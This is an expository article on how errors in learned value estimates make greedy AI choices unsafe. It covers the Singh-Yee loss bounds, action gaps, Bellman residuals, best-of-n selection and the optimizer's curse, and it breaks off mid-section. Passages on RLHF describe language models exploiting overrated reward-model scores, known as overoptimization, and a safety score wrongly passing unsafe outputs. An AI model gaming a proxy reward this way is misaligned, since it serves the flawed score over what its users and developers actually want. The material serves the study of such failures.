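# How Errors in Learned Value Estimates Lead to Unsafe Greedy Actions

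## Acting on an estimate of value

In machine learning, a value estimate is a number, learned from data, that represents how good an option is. A chess program can assign one to each legal move, and a warehouse robot can assign one to each direction it could drive. Software that trains a chatbot can assign one to each answer the chatbot could give. The simplest way to use these numbers is to choose the option with the highest estimate. Researchers call this rule greedy, and much of modern AI uses some version of it.

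Learned value estimates contain errors, however, and the greedy rule picks the option with the highest estimate, whether that estimate is high because the option is good or because the estimate is wrong. Often the difference hardly matters, but sometimes the system takes a terrible option because it has greatly overestimated that option's value.

### States, rewards and action values

Most of the terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the system is in some state (a description of its current situation), takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and enters a new state. A policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

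The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which can conflict with collecting it now. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides a wireless network to people on the ground. When its battery is low, the drone earns the most immediate reward by staying above a dense cluster of users, but it may then lose power and fail the mission. If it leaves to recharge, it gives up reward now but may earn it back later.

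Researchers usually discount rewards when adding them up over time. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9.

A value function gives the total discounted reward that a system can expect from each state onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value does the same for a state and a first action together. In the notation of van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, it is

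Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in state s, take action a, then follow the policy],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. When the policy that follows is the best one possible, the result is the optimal action value, Q*.

A system that knew Q* exactly could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest Q* in every state. It would not need to look ahead, because Q* already includes the later consequences, so "greedy" here does not mean short-sighted. But no system starts out knowing Q*. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that most interesting problems are too large for a system to learn the value of every action in every state separately, so it fits a function instead, now usually a neural network, which also estimates values for situations it has never met. They call imprecise estimates "the norm during learning".

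### When the system learns the reward as well

In a video game, the score is a known reward, so the only thing to learn is which actions lead to a high score. Many tasks have no such score. For example, nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, though most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from such preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, sampling its answers and rating each with the reward model.

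The reward model is itself a neural network. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. People compare answers in pairs, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices as well as possible. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, predicts that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so people don't have to give consistent absolute ratings, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary for the same reason.

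A game-playing system may misjudge where an action leads, but the score it eventually receives is real, so further play can expose the mistake. In RLHF, the reward is also an estimate. If a language model starts producing a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, it receives a high reward every time, and nothing in training corrects that reward until people judge the new answers. Developers can collect these judgments deliberately. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes refining the reward model with further human feedback and the updated language model. Errors can also compound because a learned value function in RLHF often depends on the reward model, so its estimates include the reward model's errors as well as its own.

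In both settings, the system ends by pushing towards whatever maximizes a learned proxy, or stand-in, for true value. True value is how good an action or output really is by the standard that matters. In a game, that is the expected score. For a chatbot's answer, it is harder to define. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization that researchers approximate with independent tests or expert review. The idealization is still needed, because an estimate can only be wrong relative to some true value.

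### Error, disappointment and loss

Three measures are easy to confuse when a system acts on estimated values. The estimation error of an option is its estimated value minus its true value, so a positive error means that the system overrates the option. Disappointment is the estimation error of the option the system chose. Performance loss, which many papers call regret, is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one.

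Suppose a delivery drone can take one of three routes. Routes A and B are ordinary, while route C is a shortcut low over a motorway, where gusts often bring drones down into the traffic. In a thousand training flights, the drone took A 600 times, B 399 times and C once, and its one flight on C happened to go well.

| Action | True value | Estimate | Estimation error | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
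| A | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 60% |
| B | 8 | 8.2 | +0.2 | 39.9% |
| C | −50 | 12 | +62 | 0.1% |

These estimates are good by an ordinary test. Their average absolute error, weighted by share of the training data, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.399 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 62, or about 0.44. They put A and B in the right order, and they are slightly too low on average, by 0.16.

The greedy choice is C. The disappointment is 12 − (−50) = 62 and the performance loss is 10 − (−50) = 60. A drone that picked routes at random in the old proportions would have averaged a true value of 9.14.

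A more suspicious tester might square the errors before averaging them, which gives about 4.0. C accounts for 96% of that figure, so the choice of measure does matter. But squaring the errors can only expose C if the test sample includes it, and a sample of 500 flights in the same proportions would contain no examples of C about three times in five.

Without C on the list, the drone takes A. It expected 9.5 and gets 10, so the disappointment is slightly negative and there is no loss. Now suppose, still without C, that the drone underrates A at 7 and correctly estimates B at 8. It takes B and gets the 8 it expected, but loses 2 compared with A, the best route. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal the error, because the error is in the estimate for A, which the drone did not take.

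Large errors can be harmless, because errors can change a greedy choice only if they differ between options. If every estimate is exactly 5 too high, A stands at 15, B at 13 and C at −45. The average error is 5, more than eleven times the 0.44 in the table, but the drone still picks A and loses nothing, though A is worth 5 less than estimated. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that uniformly overestimating action values preserves the preferences between actions, and Wahi likewise notes that a proxy reward that is off by a constant ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does.

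A uniform shift in a reward model's scores is hardly an error, because their zero point is arbitrary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift the scores of each reward model they study so that the starting policy averages zero. Disappointment is meaningful only on a common scale like this. Wahi suggests a similar correction, which takes the average gap between proxy and true reward under the new policy and subtracts the average gap under the starting policy. When every estimate is 5 too high, the corrected gap is 5 − 5 = 0. For the routes in the table, it is 62 − (−0.16), or a little over 62. Performance loss needs no such correction because it contains only true values, but for the same reason nobody can compute it from the estimates alone.

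### Optimization pressure

A system can select for high estimates weakly or strongly. In best-of-n sampling, the strength depends on n, the number of outputs drawn from a model. The system scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the score has no effect on the choice. As n grows, the method approaches a fully greedy choice among everything the model could plausibly produce.

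Researchers use a measure that also covers other methods, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, to describe how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old probability. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. OpenAI gives a special case in which the new policy draws only from a subset of the old outputs, with their relative chances unchanged. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that the old policy would have produced an output in that subset. If that chance is one in a thousand, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

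The standard formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. Taking 6,000 times as many samples raises the divergence only about sevenfold. Developers usually use reinforcement learning for stronger optimization.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is fair to assume for long texts. It can be far off when there are few possible outputs. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes.

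The three-route example also has few possible outputs, and its numbers are small enough to work out in full. The drone samples n routes in the same proportions as in training and flies the one with the highest estimate.

| n | KL by the formula | Exact KL | Chance of flying C | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 8.98 | 9.14 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.4% | 9.48 | 9.71 |
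| 10 | 1.40 | 0.52 | 1.0% | 9.52 | 9.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.90 | 63% | 11.08 | −27.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 6.91 | almost 100% | 12.00 | −50.00 |

A little selection helps because it favours A over B, and the average true value peaks at four draws. After that, further draws mainly turn up C, and by fifteen draws the drone does worse than with no selection at all. The average estimate rises throughout the table, so anyone watching only the estimates would see steady progress. Researchers use the term overoptimization for the stretch where the true value falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in experiments with language models.

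Training against a reward model favors high-scoring outputs more smoothly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as a tilt that multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. He finds that the tilt can amplify the errors of a learned reward that is misaligned with true quality. Applied to the routes, a tilt of e to the power of the estimate raises the share of C from 0.1% to 1.7%. Doubling the exponent raises it to 19%, and doubling it again raises it to 97%.

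KL divergence is a rough gauge of optimization because it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, since reinforcement learning increases it far more than best-of-n does for the same improvement.

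### What "unsafe" means

Here, an unsafe greedy action is a seriously harmful action that a system chose because it overestimated the action's value. A performance loss of 60 points in a video game does not qualify, because it injures nobody. The loss in the table is alarming only because C sends drones into traffic. The overestimate must also have changed the choice, so that with a correct estimate the system would have done something else. C meets this condition, since at its true value of −50 it would have come last. A system that correctly picks the least bad of several harmful options does not meet it, and neither does one that does harm on its operator's instructions.

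A separate safety check helps only to the extent that it is accurate. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) deals with systems that use a learned safety score to decide which outputs are acceptable, then pick the acceptable output with the highest learned reward. If the safety score wrongly accepts an unsafe output, an error in the reward estimate can then give it the highest reward score, and the system will pick it.

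The numbers for C are invented, and a real system may contain nothing like it. How worrying the example is depends on several questions it doesn't answer. If the errors stay below a known limit, how much can a greedy policy lose? Does the highest-rated option tend to be overrated even when the estimates are correct on average, and is this worse in a system that learns from its own highest estimates? How wrong do estimates become for actions that the data barely cover? When does harder optimization pick the options with the worst errors, and when does it find better options? How often have learned reward models, planners and game-playing programs failed in this way, and what makes such a failure seriously harmful? How much of the benefit of choosing well can a system keep if it relies less on its own estimates?

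## How much a greedy policy can lose

If a system makes only one choice and no estimate is wrong by more than ε, a greedy choice loses at most 2ε. At worst, the system overrates the option it takes by ε and underrates the best option by ε, so two options that are 2ε apart look equally good. The largest error among the drone's three routes was 62, so the drone could have lost at most 124, and it actually lost 60.

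Most reinforcement learning tasks involve many choices, each of which affects the states the system reaches next. A small mistake could recur at every step or lead to much worse states. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in a value function could therefore make performance arbitrarily bad. Much of the theory at the time assumed that a system stored a separate value for every state in a table instead of fitting a function. They slightly tightened a result from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas to show that the loss in performance is at most a fixed multiple of the error.

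### The theorem and its proof

Let V*(s) be the true value of state s under the best possible policy, and let V̂(s) be the system's estimate of it. To act greedily on V̂, the system scores each action by adding the expected reward to γ times the average estimated value of the next state, then takes the action with the highest score. Singh and Yee assume a finite number of states and actions. They also assume at first that the system has the correct rewards and the correct probability of reaching each next state, so the only errors are in V̂.

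The theorem is that if V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

from any starting state.

For the proof, let L be the largest loss in any state, and let z be a state where it occurs. Let a be the best action in z and b the greedy one. The system took b, so b must have looked at least as good:

R(z, a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ R(z, b) + γE_b[V̂].

Here R is the expected reward, and E_a[V̂] is the average of V̂ over the states that a may lead to. Replacing V̂ with V* changes each side by at most γε, so

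R(z, a) + γE_a[V*] ≤ R(z, b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γε.

The left side is V*(z), the value of acting optimally. The right side, without the 2γε, is the value of taking b once and acting optimally from then on. A single greedy action therefore lowers the value by at most 2γε.

But the system keeps acting greedily, so from the next state onwards it may lose up to L again, which discounting reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

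A system that learns action values has a slightly weaker guarantee. If every action value is within ε of Q*, a single greedy action can lose up to 2ε, and the limit on the total loss becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). The γ in the numerator of the state-value limit drops out because errors in action values affect the comparison between actions directly, while errors in state values are first discounted by one step. Singh and Yee also show that if the system has to estimate its rewards and those estimates are wrong by up to α, the limit for state values rises to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ).

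All these versions assume that the system finds the action with the highest estimate, which may be impossible when there are very many actions. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of online notes, shows that choosing an action whose estimate is within η of the highest adds at most η/(1 − γ) to the loss.

### A drone that never lands

The bound is tight, meaning that the loss equals it in some tasks. Suppose a drone is hovering above its landing pad. It can land and receive a reward of 0 on that step and every later one, or it can hover for another step and receive −2γε. Landing is optimal, so the true value of both states, hovering and landed, is 0.

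Suppose the drone estimates the hovering state at +ε and the landed state at −ε. Landing gets a total of 0 + γ(−ε) = −γε. Hovering gets −2γε + γε, which is also −γε. If the drone breaks the tie by hovering, it stays in the same state with the same estimates, so it keeps hovering. Its total reward is −2γε/(1 − γ), so its loss is exactly the limit. The example doesn't depend on the tie, because reducing the penalty for hovering very slightly makes the drone prefer hovering and barely changes the loss.

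*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) describes a longer version of this example, taken from a 1996 book by Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. The action-value bound is also tight, as an example with one state shows. If one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of −2ε, and the system estimates the value of both at −ε, it may take the bad action forever.

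With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the drone loses 198 although neither of its state-value estimates is off by more than 1. The loss is so much larger than the error because V* and Q* are defined assuming optimal behavior later on. Hovering for one extra step and then landing would lose only 1.98. The drone's estimate for hovering, −0.99, is a fairly good estimate of that plan's value, but the drone never carries it out.

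### When the guarantee is empty

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. No state can be worth more than 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. An error of 1 is only 1% of that range, but the theorem's bound on the loss is 198, which is useless here because no policy can lose more than 100.

| γ | Highest possible value | Loss allowed per unit of error | Error at which the guarantee is empty | Same error as a share of the highest value |
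|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 0.56 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.505 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 0.5005 | 0.05% |

The guarantee stops limiting the loss once the error reaches 1/(2γ). For a system that plans far ahead, that is about half the maximum reward for a single step, even if the values themselves are in the hundreds.

An error of this size can make a greedy policy lose all of its reward. If the drone instead earns 0.99 for landing, 0.99 for every step after that and 0 for hovering, the hovering and landed states are both worth 99. Suppose its estimates are off by about half a percent, at 99.5 for the hovering state and 98.5 for the landed state. Its two actions then tie again, and it may hover forever and earn nothing.

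The theorem is useful because it guarantees that the loss shrinks towards zero as the worst error does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the bound "pessimistic but finite", but when rewards are bounded, the loss is finite whatever the estimates are.

The multiplier also affects how much data a guarantee requires. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the bound to systems that consider risk as well as average reward. They calculate how many samples are enough to estimate every action value to within ε, and how many are enough to find a policy that loses at most ε. Apart from a logarithmic term, the second number is larger by a factor of (2γ/(1 − γ))², or about 39,000 when γ = 0.99. Both numbers are upper bounds on the samples needed, so a real system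 may need far fewer.

One response is to plan with a lower discount factor than the task has. Petrik and Scherrer (2008) showed that this can make the resulting policy significantly better when the values are approximate, although researchers had generally assumed it would make the policy worse. The bound partly explains the improvement, since lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the multiplier from 198 to 18. However, they found that the standard bounds are loose, so they proposed a second explanation.

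### The action gap

Systems often do much better than the bound guarantees. Practitioners had noticed that a system could act almost perfectly while its value estimates were still far from correct. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) explained this with the action gap, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions in a state.

If every action value in a state is wrong by less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, the greedy choice is correct. If the gap is tiny, the system may well choose the second-best action, but it loses very little at that step. The hovering drone's errors are exactly half the gap. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, its two actions are really worth 0 and −1.98, and its estimate of each is off by 0.99.

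Farahmand tested the idea on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, using a method that improved the value estimates round by round. After k rounds, the largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k. The performance loss shrank much faster, roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would leave about 8% of the original error but less than 1% of the original loss.

His theorem applies to tasks with two actions and assumes that small gaps between their values are rare, meaning that the chance of a gap between 0 and t is at most ct^ζ for some constants c and ζ. The loss is then at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the error in the value estimates. With ζ = 0, this does not improve on the classical result, but with ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

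The theorem's guarantee also depends on which states other policies can reach, which matters for safety. Farahmand measures how rare small gaps are in the states that the best policy visits, then multiplies the limit by a factor for how much more often other policies might visit any state than the best policy does. If some policy can reach a state that the best policy never visits, that factor is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is likely in any task where the system could crash but the best policy never does.

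The action gap still offers some protection against disastrous actions. An action that is much worse than the best one has a wide gap, so only a large error can make it look best. Route C was 60 worse than route A, and the drone chose it only because its errors on the two routes differed by 62.5. Gaps are narrower in systems that act many times a second. Moving the wrong way for another hundredth of a second makes little difference to a robot, so a small error can make the wrong move look best at each step, and those moves can add up to a collision.

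A similar argument works for continuous actions such as steering angles, where there is no distinct second-best action. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses how quickly value falls as an action moves away from the best one. Suppose an action at distance d from the best is worth at least gd² less, and the estimation errors of the two actions differ by at most Λd. A greedy system can prefer the worse action only if gd² ≤ Λd, so d is at most Λ/g and the loss is at most Λ²/g. Halving the errors therefore cuts the limit on the loss to a quarter here too.

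### Checking estimates against each other

A developer cannot calculate ε directly, because that requires knowing V*. A developer with a model of the task can still check whether the estimates are consistent with each other. The Bellman update recalculates each state's value from the estimated values of the states that could follow it, assuming the action that looks best. The change in a state's value is its Bellman residual. Only V* has a residual of zero in every state.

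Let δ be the largest absolute residual. Singh and Yee use a 1971 result by Evan Porteus that ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This holds because a Bellman update moves each estimate by at most δ, and the largest error afterwards is at most γε, so ε ≤ δ + γε.

Substituting this into the original theorem limits the loss to 2γδ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800δ when γ = 0.99. *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994) gives a much tighter limit, which *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (Petrik and Zilberstein, 2010) writes as 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ. The estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of both the best possible value and the value the greedy policy achieves, so those two values differ by at most twice that amount. If the Bellman update never raises an estimate, the limit is half as large, because the estimate is then at least as high as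 both values.

The residual is a poor measure of how accurate the values are. If every estimate is 1 too high, the largest residual is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The hovering drone's estimates are also wrong by 1, but in opposite directions, and their largest residual is 1.99. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found more generally that the residual is only weakly related to value error, and attributed this to errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation cancelling out.

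But the residual predicts performance loss rather well in these two cases. The uniform error causes no loss, and the residual gives a limit of 2. The drone's errors cause a loss of 198, and the limit is 398. Fujimoto and colleagues identify a more serious problem. They show that when developers measure residuals only on a finite set of data, infinitely many wrong value functions can have a residual of exactly zero. For example, suppose the data contain a step with no reward from state A to state B, but nothing that happens after B. With γ = 0.99, a system could value B at 1,000 and A at 990, and the residual on this data would be zero.

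Minimizing the largest residual is also hard. Petrik and Zilberstein proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Common algorithms minimize squared residuals instead, although most of the guarantees concern the largest residual. Petrik and Zilberstein add that simulating the policy is often the only reliable way to find its loss precisely, which can take a lot of computation.

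### Errors in every round

Many methods alternate between estimating values and acting on them. In policy iteration, a system estimates the values of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those estimates and repeats. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in their 1996 book that if each round's estimates are wrong by up to ε, the long-run loss can be as high as

2γε/(1 − γ)².

Each round multiplies the existing loss by at most γ, but new errors can add as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). If every round reaches both limits, the loss eventually levels off at 2γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 19,800 instead of 198.

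Value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update, has the same limit. Its errors can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), and the greedy policy can then lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that total.

Scherrer and Lesner show that this limit is also tight. Their example is an endless row of states. In each state, the system can move one step closer to the exit without penalty, or stay where it is and take a penalty that grows with its distance from the exit. In each round, the errors make staying look as good as moving in only one state, which is one step further from the exit each time. At γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 198ε after the first round and about 12,600ε after a hundred, and it approaches 19,800ε as the rounds continue. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends the result to a method that combines policy and value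 iteration. Errors in a real system are very unlikely to follow exactly this pattern, but a limit on their size does not rule it out.

To reduce the loss, Scherrer and Lesner keep the policies from earlier rounds and cycle through them, one step at a time, starting with the newest. In their example, each policy gets stuck in a different state, so the system incurs the penalty for staying only once before the next policy moves it on. If the cycle is long enough, the limit on the loss falls back to 2γε/(1 − γ).

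Policy iteration with approximate values may never settle on a single policy. In *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2011) describes how it can keep switching between several policies, and uses Tetris as a test case. The limit on the loss still applies, because it covers all the policies that the method keeps returning to.

### What the theorem leaves open

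Singh and Yee's theorem requires a limit on the error in every state. Training does not provide one, because it usually minimizes an average error over the data. *Value Function Approximation and Policy Performance*, a 2004 MIT lecture note, describes uniformly accurate estimates as unrealistic for problems of practical size. Singh and Yee also wrote that there were few theoretical guarantees of getting good estimates, and that other researchers had informally reported difficulty getting them. But a large error in some states may not matter. In the lecture note's example of a queue that is almost always short, estimates that are badly wrong for very long queues can still produce a good policy, provided they are accurate for the lengths that usually occur.

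A small loss can mean complete failure, as Singh and Yee warn. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces that reward to about 0.0066 at the start, so a robot that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Even if every state value is accurate to within 0.0001, the theorem allows a loss of 0.0198, so it cannot rule this failure out.

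They advise choosing rewards and discount factors carefully for this reason. If γ is 0.999, a policy that never reaches the goal loses about 0.61. The multiplier also rises, from 198 to 1,998, but the errors can still be about nine times as large before the theorem stops ruling out complete failure.

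## Why the best-looking option disappoints: the optimizer's curse

A limit on the largest error does not show what usually happens. Even when estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, a system that chooses the highest of several will, on average, overrate the option it chooses.

Suppose a flight on route C, the shortcut over the motorway, is worth 12 if it goes well and −112 if the drone comes down, and each happens half the time, so the true value is −50. Many drones train separately, and each tries C once. Half of them estimate C at 12 and half at −112, so their estimates average −50 and are unbiased. The drones with the low estimate never fly C again. The others prefer C to route A, which they correctly value at 10, and they all overestimate C by 62.

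Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of each of a company's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

### The proof

Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then V_k is at least V_m, because the system chose k, and μ_k is at most μ_m, because m is the best option. It follows that

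V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The left side is the disappointment. The right side is the estimation error of the truly best option, which averages zero if that option's estimate is unbiased. So the average disappointment cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that this average is zero only when the system is certain to pick the best option. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed (bell curve).

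The same quantities also connect disappointment to performance loss:

V_k − μ_k = (V_m − μ_m) + (V_k − V_m) + (μ_m − μ_k).

If the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket averages zero. The second is the chosen option's estimated lead over the truly best option, which is never negative, and the third is the performance loss. The average loss therefore cannot exceed the average disappointment. Across all the drones, including the half that stay on route A, the average disappointment is 31 and the average loss is 30. The bound applies only to averages, as the earlier example of a drone that underrates A shows.

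### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, several options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their results for up to ten options and gives the formula behind them. If a single estimate has probability F(v) of falling below v, the chance that all n estimates do is F(v)ⁿ. When the true value is 0, one estimate has a 99.87% chance of being below 3, but the chance that a thousand estimates all are is only 26%.

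| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 options to 100 raises the expected largest error by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 0.73. This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. The resulting overestimation matters more in Q-learning, which takes a maximum over estimated values at every update.

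Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If one option is much better than the rest, the system nearly always chooses it, and because its estimate is unbiased, there is little disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment look much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed it out. The original numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

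| Δ | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Performance loss follows a different pattern. At Δ = 0 the system chooses no better than chance, but it loses nothing because the options are equal. At Δ = 1 it chooses wrongly 27% of the time, and each wrong choice loses 1 or 2 in value. At Δ = 3 each wrong choice loses more, but wrong choices are rare.

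The disappointment is smaller when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always match, the average disappointment is zero. If they are always opposite, the system always picks the estimate that is too high, and the disappointment is the full amount. A thousand nearly identical chatbot answers may cause much less disappointment than the table suggests, because a reward model is likely to misjudge them all in the same way.

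### Relatives and forerunners

Economists had already described a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to three oil company engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. When many companies estimate the value of the same land, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it may pay more than the land is worth or make less profit than it expected. In one experiment Thaler describes, students bid for jars worth $8. Their guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

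The optimizer's curse needs only one decision maker with several options, whereas an auction has many bidders and one item. The auction problem is also harder, because each bidder has to work out what winning implies about the other bidders' estimates. Many authors now use "winner's curse" for both effects.

A system can choose overestimated options even without comparing them. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this problem for a decision maker who accepts any option with an estimate above some threshold. Suppose a company accepts a project only if its estimate exceeds 1. If the project is really worth 0 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the accepted estimates average about 1.53. A chatbot that stops at the first answer to pass a minimum score has the same problem.

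Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be further from the average than the true value is. It occurs even when nobody chooses anything. It also works in both directions, so an option with an unusually low estimate is probably better than it looks. But *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) points out that companies reject the projects that look bad, so they only find out about the ones they overrated.

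The basic observation is much older than the name "optimizer's curse". Rasmusen credits Keith Brown, who pointed out in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (Brown, 1974) that a company's forecasts for the projects it adopts will look too optimistic, because it rejects projects with low forecasts. J. Richard Harrison and James March analysed the effect in 1984, and Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from them.

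Investors often divide their money among assets using a method that balances estimated returns against estimated risk. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that this method tends to maximize the effects of errors in the estimates, and that it can do worse than putting an equal amount into each asset.

In 2006, Mark Kritzman dismissed as hype the claim that portfolio optimizers magnify errors in their inputs. Michaud (2019) replied by simulating one of Kritzman's own examples, a portfolio of eight countries' stock markets. At one level of risk aversion, the best portfolio scored 4.6 with the correct inputs, and an equal split scored 4.5. When the optimizer estimated its inputs from 60 months of simulated returns, its portfolios averaged 3.4. However, Michaud runs a firm that sells a rival method, and the eight markets had nearly identical returns, which left little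 to gain from optimizing. *Error Maximization* agrees that optimizers put too much into overrated assets, but calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to errors.

Disappointment alone does not show whether a system could have chosen better. Brown's companies might have had no better projects to choose, while Michaud's investors could have done better by ignoring their estimates.

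### When the top estimate is still the best choice

Suppose all the options are equally hard to measure, their errors are independent, and nothing known in advance favours one over another. Then a higher estimate is always stronger evidence that an option is good. On average, the top-ranked option will still turn out worse than its estimate, but that is no reason to choose the second-ranked option instead.

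In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a donor choosing among 30 charities. The charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 simulations, the donor typically overestimated the charity with the highest estimate by about 50 lives. That charity was still the best one slightly more than half the time, and usually in the top three when it wasn't.

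In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes that a naive estimate of what an optimizer's decisions are worth will be too high, even though the decisions themselves are not bad. His example is a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and someone then picks one of two options. Picking the option that looks better in each situation is reasonable, but adding up the estimates for those options overstates the value of the whole tree.

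### When some options are harder to measure

The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a system has 10 options worth 1 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1,000 options worth 0, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 1. All the estimates are unbiased.

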